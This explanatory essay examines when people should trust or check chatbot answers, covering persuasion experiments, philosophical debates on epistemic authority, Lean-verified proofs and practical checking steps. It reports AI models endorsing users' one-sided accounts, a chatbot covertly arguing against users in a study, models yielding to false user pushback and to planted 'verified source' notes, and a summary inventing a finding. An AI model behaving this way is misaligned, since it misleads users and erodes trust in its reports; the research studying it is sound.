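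Users seem to like this treatment, since they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether it rose because the models changed, the users changed or different kinds of people gave ratings.

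### Asking a chatbot who is right

Some users asked Claude to settle their disputes with partners, neighbours, relatives and employers, using questions such as "who is right?" and "am I wrong?" Claude sometimes divided the blame in percentages. In a private chat, it normally gets only the user's side, so its verdict depends on what the user chose to tell it.

People also do this publicly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that users now summon AI into political debates online. When someone calls on a chatbot beneath a disputed post, the post's writer and other readers can see the reply. The request shows only that this person hopes others will accept the chatbot's verdict. Their reaction when it sides with their opponent is better evidence. They have treated it as an authority if they concede, but were only looking for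 an ally if they call it biased. Counting how often people summon chatbots would therefore exaggerate the chatbots' authority.

### How much a chatbot can change people's minds

If people let chatbots settle arguments, the companies that run them might gain power over public opinion. How much power they gain depends partly on how persuasive the chatbots are. Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, some of whom later returned for coaching.

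| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI changed people's agreement by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat on another topic. Debaters still lost after coaching that included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

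The AI seems to have won largely by giving more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters in the first experiment wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A reader who receives several paragraphs of claims in a second can check very few of them, and might reasonably take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

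People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they consider fixed. If so, people can give way to a chatbot without believing that it knows better.

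These experiments put people into conversations meant to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

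Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

This is the best evidence here about everyday influence, and it should reduce the fear that a company could quietly shift a country's politics through small talk. But it doesn't rule out every kind of influence. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so people who rarely discussed economics may have seen few arguments. It also always argued against the user's view, and one that strengthened existing views might have a different effect. A user who asks a chatbot which side of a political argument is right has also started an open conversation herself, although a chatbot that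 answers fairly isn't trying to convert her.

### Shared errors and second opinions

Even a chatbot that never tries to persuade anyone can make people's beliefs more alike. Most American users rely on a few products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, while one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) raises concerns about "manufactured consensus" and notes that most of the larger models lean slightly left politically on average.

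Suppose 100 tenants have the same question about rent. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 90% chance of being right, about ten tenants will get a wrong answer, which they may discover by talking to neighbours who heard something different. If they all ask one chatbot that is right on 90% of such questions and gives everyone the same answer, all 100 will be misled on one question in ten. The average number of misled tenants is the same, but nobody in the building has a different answer that could reveal the mistake. The ten staff members at The Markup who all got the same wrong answer about housing vouchers had no differing answer to compare either, but they knew the law. An advantage of a shared error is that the developer can correct it for everyone at once if somebody notices it.

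Chatbots can also expose people to views they would otherwise avoid. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when a chatbot presented them, because they saw it as less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human source. There is preliminary evidence that this can reduce hostility towards people on the other side.

Access to a second opinion gives patients, tenants and clients some protection against bad professionals. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, the doctor is wrong in ten, and the chatbot contradicts him in nine of those. A patient who relied on the doctor alone might have noticed none of these mistakes. But the chatbot also contradicts him in nine cases where he is right, so a contradiction is a good reason to ask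 again but doesn't by itself justify believing the chatbot.

Whether a patient should ever trust the chatbot over the doctor is a separate question that depends on how reliable each is. The calculation also assumes that the two make different mistakes. If the doctor got his answer from the same chatbot the patient uses at home, her check will usually confirm that answer even when it is wrong.

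## Deciding when it is right to defer to a machine

A patient whose doctor and chatbot are equally reliable has no reason to side with either when they disagree. More often one source is more reliable than the other, and the less reliable one may be the person asking. Suppose the tenant thought that a cap protected her building, and the chatbot tells her that it doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether she should always defer to a chatbot that is right about rent law more often than she is, even though it seems obvious that she should. They also disagree about what should happen to the reasons she had for her own view.

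### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz argued for preemption mainly about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. As Jäger describes the view, someone who learns what an authority thinks should adopt that opinion and base her belief only on the fact that the authority holds it. She needn't forget her own reasons, but they no longer support her belief.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. If an authority is right more often than I am, I can match its record by following it every time. If I overrule it whenever my own reasons seem good enough, I will end up somewhere between its record and mine.

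Suppose the chatbot is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions about rent, the tenant is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. The chatbot alone will be right on 27, and the tenant alone on 7. They disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those, or 79%. The tenant will get 90 questions right if she always follows the chatbot, but 80 if she follows it in only half of their disagreements.

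In general, if the machine is right with probability m and the user with probability u, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

m(1 − u) / (m(1 − u) + u(1 − m))

### Being surer than the machine is reliable

The tenant's 70% is an average, and she will know some things much better than others. Suppose the question is whether her building was already standing in 1990, and she has seen the date carved above the door. If she is right on 97% of questions she can answer this way, and the chatbot is right on 90% of them, she will be right in about 78% of their disagreements.

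| The user is right | The machine is right | The machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 90% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 97% | 90% | 22% |
| 97% | 99% | 75% |

The last row shows why the chatbot's average accuracy isn't enough. Questions that are easy for the tenant may be easy for the chatbot too, and if it is right on 99% of them, she should still defer to it. She needs to know how often it is right on the questions she is sure about, not on rent law as a whole.

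She also has to be well calibrated. If she feels 97% sure but is right on only 85% of such questions, a chatbot that is right on 90% of them will be right in 61% of their disagreements. People are often poorly calibrated. In the logic-problem experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Even a well-calibrated user may gain little by making exceptions to deferring. Suppose the tenant is right 97% of the time on a tenth of her questions and 67% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. If she trusts herself on that tenth and the chatbot on everything else, she will be right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% if she always defers. If she is overconfident and is right only 80% of the time on that tenth, her overall accuracy will be 89%, which is worse than if she always deferred. Making exceptions helps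 much more when the user has first-hand knowledge of many of the questions, like a doctor who has examined the patient.

### Objections to preemption

A layperson may have a good reason that an authority has never considered. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane without answering. Bocheński obeyed, but the instructor had apparently never heard his reasons, which may have been good.

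The philosophers Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that an authority's domain ends where a layperson has an equally good method. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and you look up on a clear night and can't see it, she no longer has authority on the question. Jäger objects that she would also lose her authority if you did see the comet, even though that would prove her right. The dispute makes little practical difference to the tenant, because on either view she may believe the date above her door.

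Katherine Dormandy objects that when an authority agrees with you, its belief together with a separate reason of your own supports the conclusion better than its belief alone. The tenant's results support this. When the tenant and the chatbot agree, they are right on 63 of 66 questions, or 95%. When they disagree, the chatbot is right on 79%. If the tenant replaced her own reasons with the chatbot's verdict, she would be 90% sure either way, which is too doubtful when they agree and too confident when they disagree.

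Preemption can therefore give someone the right answer but leave them with too much or too little confidence in it. This matters when a mistake would have serious consequences. Suppose a neighbour needs to be 90% sure before he withholds his rent. If his record is the same as the tenant's, he can act when the chatbot agrees with him, but he should find out more when it disagrees.

Preemptionists worry that adding your own reasons counts them twice, because the authority has often considered them already. Jäger thinks it is far from clear how to spell this worry out, but changing the numbers in the example shows when it applies. Suppose the tenant formed her view from the same web pages as the chatbot, and they are now both wrong on the same 8 questions in 100 instead of 3, while their overall records are still 90% for the chatbot and 70% for her. When they agree, they are right on only 68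 questions out of 76, or 89%, so her agreement gives no extra reason to trust the chatbot's answer. Dormandy's argument works only if the second reason is still informative once you know what the authority thinks.

Jennifer Lackey's objection is about people who have chosen bad authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists will probably judge potential authorities by that community's standards. If she follows preemption, she then sets aside the reasons that might have corrected her. Jäger's definition excludes such false authorities, but that doesn't help someone inside the community, who can't tell them from real ones.

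Jäger also thinks preemption is a poor way to gain understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their own reasons were good, which were bad, and why, rather than drop them all and adopt hers.

Lackey thinks preemption is never the right response to an authority. Jäger, Dormandy and others take a more moderate view and allow it when a layperson has no idea what the answer is and knows that the authority is highly reliable. This is the first row of the table, and it describes many of the questions people ask chatbots. The moderate view seems right to the extent that people know how reliable the machine is.

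### Lange's total evidence view

Lange argues that the objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users who know that a system does well on average may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. The tenant could easily assume that it had considered the age of her building, though she never mentioned it. A doctor who drops their own reading of a scan in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no medical reasons for it. Lange also writes that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that normally warns us when an expert is out of their depth. This claim is too strong for today's chatbots, which can express doubt, though not always where they are likely to be wrong.

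Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason, to be weighed with one's own. On this version of the view, a user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
2. There are signs that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
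4. The user has independent evidence that the system may plausibly have missed.

Otherwise, she should defer. She weighs her own reasons only when one of the conditions holds, so the rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. It works well for the carved date, which is evidence the chatbot may have missed. If she has only a hunch that a cap applies, she should follow the chatbot under this rule. That is the right choice, but the rule doesn't lower her confidence from 90% to 79%.

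Lange claims that the view gives a reason for human oversight that rests on accuracy, not on morality or politics, and that it explains why people can be right to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable. Lange also claims that it should keep experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for the four conditions. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that last prediction. The doctors there were presumably still meant to examine the screen themselves, yet they seem to have got worse at finding growths when they worked without the AI.

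Few current systems would qualify as authorities by Lange's standards. A system would have to show sustained accuracy in its domain, allow continuing checks on its reliability, and give users a way to tell when one of the four conditions holds. Narrow systems for reading medical images come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

### Whether ordinary users can apply the conditions

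A hospital that buys an imaging system can read the trial that validated it, but probably nobody has measured how often a general chatbot is right about rent caps in the tenant's city. Taken strictly, Lange's first condition would therefore stop the tenant from deferring to a chatbot about her rent, even one that was right 99% of the time. This seems too cautious for someone whose alternative is to guess.

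She could instead check the chatbot's record on similar questions, but she would need a lot of them. Suppose she checks 20 of its answers and finds 18 correct. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, and at 70% it would be no better than she is. Developers also change their products, so a record from last spring may not describe the chatbot she is using now.

Recurring errors are even harder for one person to detect. A landlord who asked New York's chatbot about housing vouchers only once could not tell from that answer that the error was recurring.

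The third condition requires the tenant to find another authority and judge whether it is comparably reliable, which is the kind of judgement she hoped to avoid by deferring. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing what they say because they are authorities. It also points out that laypeople have different evidence available to them. For example, a tenant whose sister is a housing lawyer can apply this condition by calling her.

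Ordinary users have the best chance of checking the fourth condition, because they know their own circumstances. The tenant can reread her question and see that she never gave the age of her building. But she also has to know that the age matters, and she may learn this only from a source that explains the rule.

An organisation can do much more. The manager of the housing office could have a lawyer mark a few hundred of the chatbot's answers and look for repeated mistakes, then repeat the check when the product changes. Her staff would then have a record of how accurate the chatbot is on the questions they actually ask. Without that work, Lange's rule is mostly a description of what individual users would need to know.

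### Whether a machine can be an authority at all

So far, a chatbot has counted as an authority if it is reliable enough. Some philosophers reject this because they think that an authority must know or understand much more than a novice, and that a language model knows and understands nothing. Rico Hauswald thinks we should revise the standard definition so that language models can qualify. Lange similarly argues that if AI systems already serve people as authorities, a definition that requires an authority to have beliefs is probably wrong.

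Moti Mizrahi criticised this proposal in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, arguing in part that language models don't deserve epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Magnus argues that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit in this sense.

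A language model has no concern for the truth, but neither does a thermometer, and we believe a thermometer because its readings follow the temperature. Respect may be the wrong attitude towards a language model if it means admiring someone's honesty and care. The tenant doesn't need to admire a source to have a good reason to believe it, but she does need evidence that its answers are usually right.

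Magnus doubts that users can easily get this evidence. You can judge an ordinary source by testing it on what you already know. If a guidebook is accurate about your own town, you can reasonably trust it about the next one, because it would be a coincidence if the author's knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. Magnus found, however, that ChatGPT 3.5 could describe a well-known philosophical argument quite well and then go badly wrong on the closely related but obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. It once credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the name alone shows that Popper and Lewis are wrong.

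That model is long out of date, and current chatbots can look up an unfamiliar term, but the example still shows why results on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. Magnus concludes, applying a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins, that we shouldn't trust chatbots without a reason we can explain clearly. A measured record of accuracy on the same kind of question would be such a reason, but always sounding sensible would not.

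Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reach a more negative conclusion from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and intellectual character of the knower. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. But a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. AI alone can hold only weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. On this view, a patient should ask how well the radiologist works with the software as well as how accurate the software is. That is sensible in a hospital, but it leaves the tenant, who is using her chatbot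 alone, without an expert.

Authority may not require expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the analogy between AI and human experts was meant only to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and something like an expert, categories that philosophers have usually treated as separate.

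Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, calls what we learn from a chatbot "technology-based belief", a separate category for beliefs that have a non-human source, like a gauge reading, but come in words, like testimony. A driver can infer how much petrol is in the tank from the fuel gauge because the petrol causes the needle to move. A chatbot's answer is instead a claim in words, which she can assess on its own merits. It isn't testimony in the usual sense either, since most philosophers think that someone who testifies must intend to tell you something, be responsible for its truth, and be a proper object of trust.

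The category describes the tenant's situation well, but it doesn't specify when such a belief is justified. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* objects that inventing or revising concepts in this way does little to answer the important questions, such as which AI systems to rely on. It recommends treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use a model, without claiming that it is one. The tenant could then ask what she would ask of a person, such as how the chatbot could know this and whether it has been right before. But she would have to remember that a chatbot's fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge than a person's.

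In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. By that standard, most users could not justify a belief by citing a machine's word, since providers' disclaimers usually refuse that responsibility. The requirement is probably too strict. If a chatbot had been right on 990 of the last 1,000 questions about rent, a tenant would have good reason to believe its next answer even if nobody vouched for it. Responsibility matters for a different reason, because it gives her someone who has to explain a mistake and may have to pay for it.

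### Answers that carry their own proof

A machine can sometimes give an answer in a form that removes most of the need to trust it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No mathematician can verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, lets them build on a result wherever it appeared.

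In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Readers don't have to judge the model's mathematical ability to accept the results checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number of Lean-checked manuscripts at 162 shortly after the release, and in November the Xena Project put the share with checkable proof code at about 45%. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain problems, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* records.

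A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A small part of the Lean software, called the kernel, checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics, even in proofs that nobody could read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean reported that the code had passed and expressed "full confidence" in the proof (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

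Lean's kernel checks proofs by applying fixed rules, while a language model predicts likely text, so using one program to check the other is less circular than it may look. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect the kernel's result. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the others. Readers still defer to a machine, but this one satisfies Lange's conditions far better than a chatbot does, because it has a narrow domain and there are comparable authorities whose results would differ if it made a mistake.

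The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one people care about. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, which describes a much older system, gives an example of a faulty statement. The problem is to prove that a + b = 0. The Lean version assumes that f(x) = ax + b for every x, that f(x) = bx + a for every x, and that a and b are different. The second assumption should evidently have defined another function, g, which appears later in the statement without a definition.

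This small slip makes the assumptions contradict each other. When x is 0, the first gives f(0) = b and the second gives f(0) = a, so a and b would have to be both equal and different. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also have accepted a proof that a + b = 7. The proof OpenAI's system found sets x to 0 and relies on this contradiction. The theorem the problem's author had in mind is true, but this proof doesn't establish it.

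A statement can also be correct and still be weaker than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. After the Lean code came out, the mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that kind unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit argues that OpenAI proved a different theorem from the one its announcement suggested, not that a step in the proof fails, and it took someone who knew the prize problem to see this.

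Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, though a reader must also check that the definitions behind those lines are the usual ones. Definitions alone can be a lot of work. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how AI agents at Axiom Math translated a reference work of about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean, in which thousands of definitions and theorems had to fit together.

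Such methods have some use outside mathematics. Mehta mentions researchers in France who used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Somebody could also use them to prove that a rent calculator always applies the cap as the programmers wrote it. A lawyer would still have to confirm that the programmers' version matches the law, and the tenant would have to enter the right year for her building.

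## Checking an answer and keeping the habit

Few answers come with a proof that a computer can check, so people usually have to do the checking themselves. Five steps are enough for most questions:

1. Before asking, write down your own answer, or "I don't know".
2. Decide whether the machine's answer is worth checking.
3. Open its source and find the passage that supports it.
4. Compare it with an independent source.
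5. Write down how you now know.

The tenant could start by writing a note like this: "Notice: one month, probably enough. Cap: don't know. Building: 1987, from the date above the door." This takes less than a minute. If the chatbot then changes her mind, she can see from the note that it did. The note also reminds her to mention the building's age, which she left out when she first asked.

### When a check is worth the time

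Checking pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of checking

The tenant's rent is going up from $1,000 to $1,120. If the law allowed an increase of only 5%, she would overpay by $70 a month, or about $400 over the six months left on her lease. Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of such questions wrong, and a check would catch 80% of its errors. Checking then saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × $400 = $16 on average. If her time is worth $20 an hour, the check is worth up to 48 minutes. If only $20 were at stake, checking would save her 80 cents on average and be worth less than two and a half minutes.

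Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. The tenant should clearly do both when $400 is at stake, but for $20 the quick check is barely worth the time and the longer read is not.

She doesn't know the error rate is 5%, but with $400 at stake she doesn't need to know it precisely. Even if the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, checking would save her $3.20 on average and take two minutes of her time, worth 67 cents.

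The rule ignores the harm a check can do. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Suppose a check leads the tenant to reject a right answer 2% of the time, and she loses $400 by refusing to pay rent she owes. This reduces the value of checking by 0.95 × 0.02 × $400 = $7.60, from $16 to $8.40. A careless check could easily do more harm than good.

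Nobody can check everything. *The Decision to Verify* cites research that found 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. It makes more sense to apply the rule to single claims than to whole answers. In the tenant's case, most of the money depends on the claim about the cap.

The loss from a wrong answer may also fall on someone else. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A housing office that passes on a chatbot's answers should therefore consider what its tenants could lose when it decides which answers to check.

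### Finding the passage

The tenant now asks the chatbot for the source of its claim about the cap and for the exact sentence it relied on. Illingworth recommends asking for both, and telling the chatbot to mark anything it can't source as unverified. Users can save these instructions in the chatbot's settings so they don't have to repeat them.

Illingworth has good reason to insist on the original source. In April 2026, he asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary included a claim that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what people thought about environmental change. They had not studied memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. He noticed the mistake only because the paper was his, but anyone could have caught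 it by searching the paper for the number.

He writes that chatbots have since almost stopped giving him references that don't exist. Now the usual problem he finds is that the source is real but the summary overstates it, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. A chatbot can also invent a quotation, so the user has to check that the quoted sentence appears in the source.

Even a genuine quotation may not support the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tests chatbots by splitting their answers into single claims and comparing each claim with the cited evidence. The tenant can do the same. Suppose the chatbot quotes a sentence from the city's housing page that exempts buildings finished in 1990 or later from the cap. The sentence is on the page, but her building dates from 1987. The paragraph above that sentence sets a cap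 of 5% for older buildings, so her landlord can charge at most $1,050, not $1,120.

### Comparing an independent source

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it and its claims. The tenant should do this before she refuses to pay, because the city's page may be out of date. Opening more search results may not help, since a letting agent's blog that copied the city's page would repeat any mistake in it. A call to the city's rent office is better, because the staff work with the current rules and might know about a change that hasn't reached the website.

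Lateral reading would have been a poor way to catch the invented 27%, because someone who searched for poetry and memory might have found other studies that made the figure look plausible. The best way to check whether a chatbot has described a paper correctly is to open the paper. An independent source then helps to show whether the paper itself is right.

If the rent office confirms the cap, the tenant has a comparably reliable authority that disagrees with the chatbot, which is one of Lange's reasons for withholding deference. She can then write down how she knows, so that she can look it up again when the landlord writes next year: "Cap is 5% for buildings finished before 1990. City housing page, 3 March, confirmed by phone with the rent office. Date above door: 1987."

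### Checks that go back to a machine

Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is much quicker, but it relies on the same system that gave the answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested five models in conversations where a user kept asserting something false. When a model rejected the claim at first, it later gave in 25% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. So if the chatbot backs down when the tenant objects, that is only weak evidence that its answer was wrong.

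The wording of a question also affects whether a model corrects a mistake in it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages. The models generally objected more often when asked directly whether a statement was true than when a student or professor asked for reading on it. They objected less to statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. Of the replies to requests for reading, 29% mixed objections with affirmation, and the affirmation usually came first. In a study with 300 people, readers could take such a reply as neutral or even as agreement. The tenant would do better to ask "Is it true that no cap applies to a building from 1987?" than "Where can I read about why no cap applies to my building?"

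A second chatbot may make the same mistake as the first, especially if both read the same pages. It may also accept an error that it could detect in a simpler task. The models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* could often spot an impossible statistic when it was shown alone. For example, every model caught a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 customers at least 95% of the time. But bogus figures still swayed the models when they had to combine several sources.

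This suggests giving a second chatbot one claim at a time. But when the researchers asked the models to review claims for statistical problems, the models criticised every sound claim too, so a second chatbot's complaint is useful mainly if it names a specific fault that the user can look up. Telling the models to think critically about all the sources made no meaningful difference, and stricter instructions made some models rely less on valid figures as well as invalid ones.

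Models also defer to sources. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note saying "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. A harmless factual note changed at most 2.9% of answers in the models where they tested one, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. More authoritative wording generally had more influence. In most of the models, the note also had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

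The test used planted notes rather than live web searches, and newer models may do better. It also counted only cases in which deferring to a verified source was wrong, although deferring to one is usually right. But the same problem could arise when the tenant pastes a page from a landlords' association into a second chatbot to check the first one's answer. If the page calls itself an official guide, the second chatbot may simply repeat it.

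### What a change to a tool has to achieve

Chatbot developers, and the offices that use chatbots, can also try to make users check more or defer less. Almost any change that makes people more suspicious will also make them reject some good answers. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and a change makes its users reject 10% more of its answers, whether right or wrong. In 1,000 answers, they will avoid 5 mistakes and reject 95 correct answers.

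In general, if the chatbot is wrong with probability e, a change that lowers how often people follow wrong answers by a points and right answers by b points helps when

e × a > (1 − e) × b

This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and that people who reject a wrong answer find the right one. At an error rate of 5%, a must be more than 19 times b, and the required ratio rises as chatbots become more accurate.

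Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies. All of them examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. A study that finds less reliance may therefore not show whether people checked more or just trusted less.

### Warnings

The easiest change is to add a line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's usual warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. They changed it 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

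The students were already reluctant to follow the advice, so the warning couldn't reduce their trust much. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject clearly wrong advice.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested that in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of fictitious tissue samples showed more dark or more light cells. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples, and was always wrong about the ten with one mix of colours. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on samples with the mix the AI got wrong.

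| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
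| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made fewer errors than people told nothing, though the difference was statistically reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The group that read "80% correct" fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. People who had the AI made about eight times as many errors on the misleading samples as people who worked alone, whether or not they had read the warning.

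The warnings rarely led participants to reject good advice, since error rates on the samples that the AI got right hardly changed. But participants could see the colours for themselves, so a warning only had to make them trust their eyes. The tenant can't see whether a rent cap applies, and a warning that the chatbot may be wrong doesn't give her a way to find out.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. With a warning like "This chatbot often ignores the age of a building," the tenant would know what to check.

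General training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. The course evidently did not fully protect them, though the trial doesn't show whether it helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

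### Buttons and displayed sources

A tool can also make checking easier. In the experiment with the chatty health assistant, Liao and Sundar gave some participants a small warning icon, some a button they had to click to verify the answer, some a button they could ignore, and some nothing. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and that nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it.

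This shows that a convenient button can get many people to check. But the assistant was wrong every time, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the button would lead people to reject a right answer. A mandatory button would also take time on every question, including those not worth checking under the cost rule, and clicking it would probably become routine, like accepting cookies.

Showing sources with an answer has mixed effects. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, whereas explanations could make people rely on the system more. Both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, though this may matter little if people open the sources instead.

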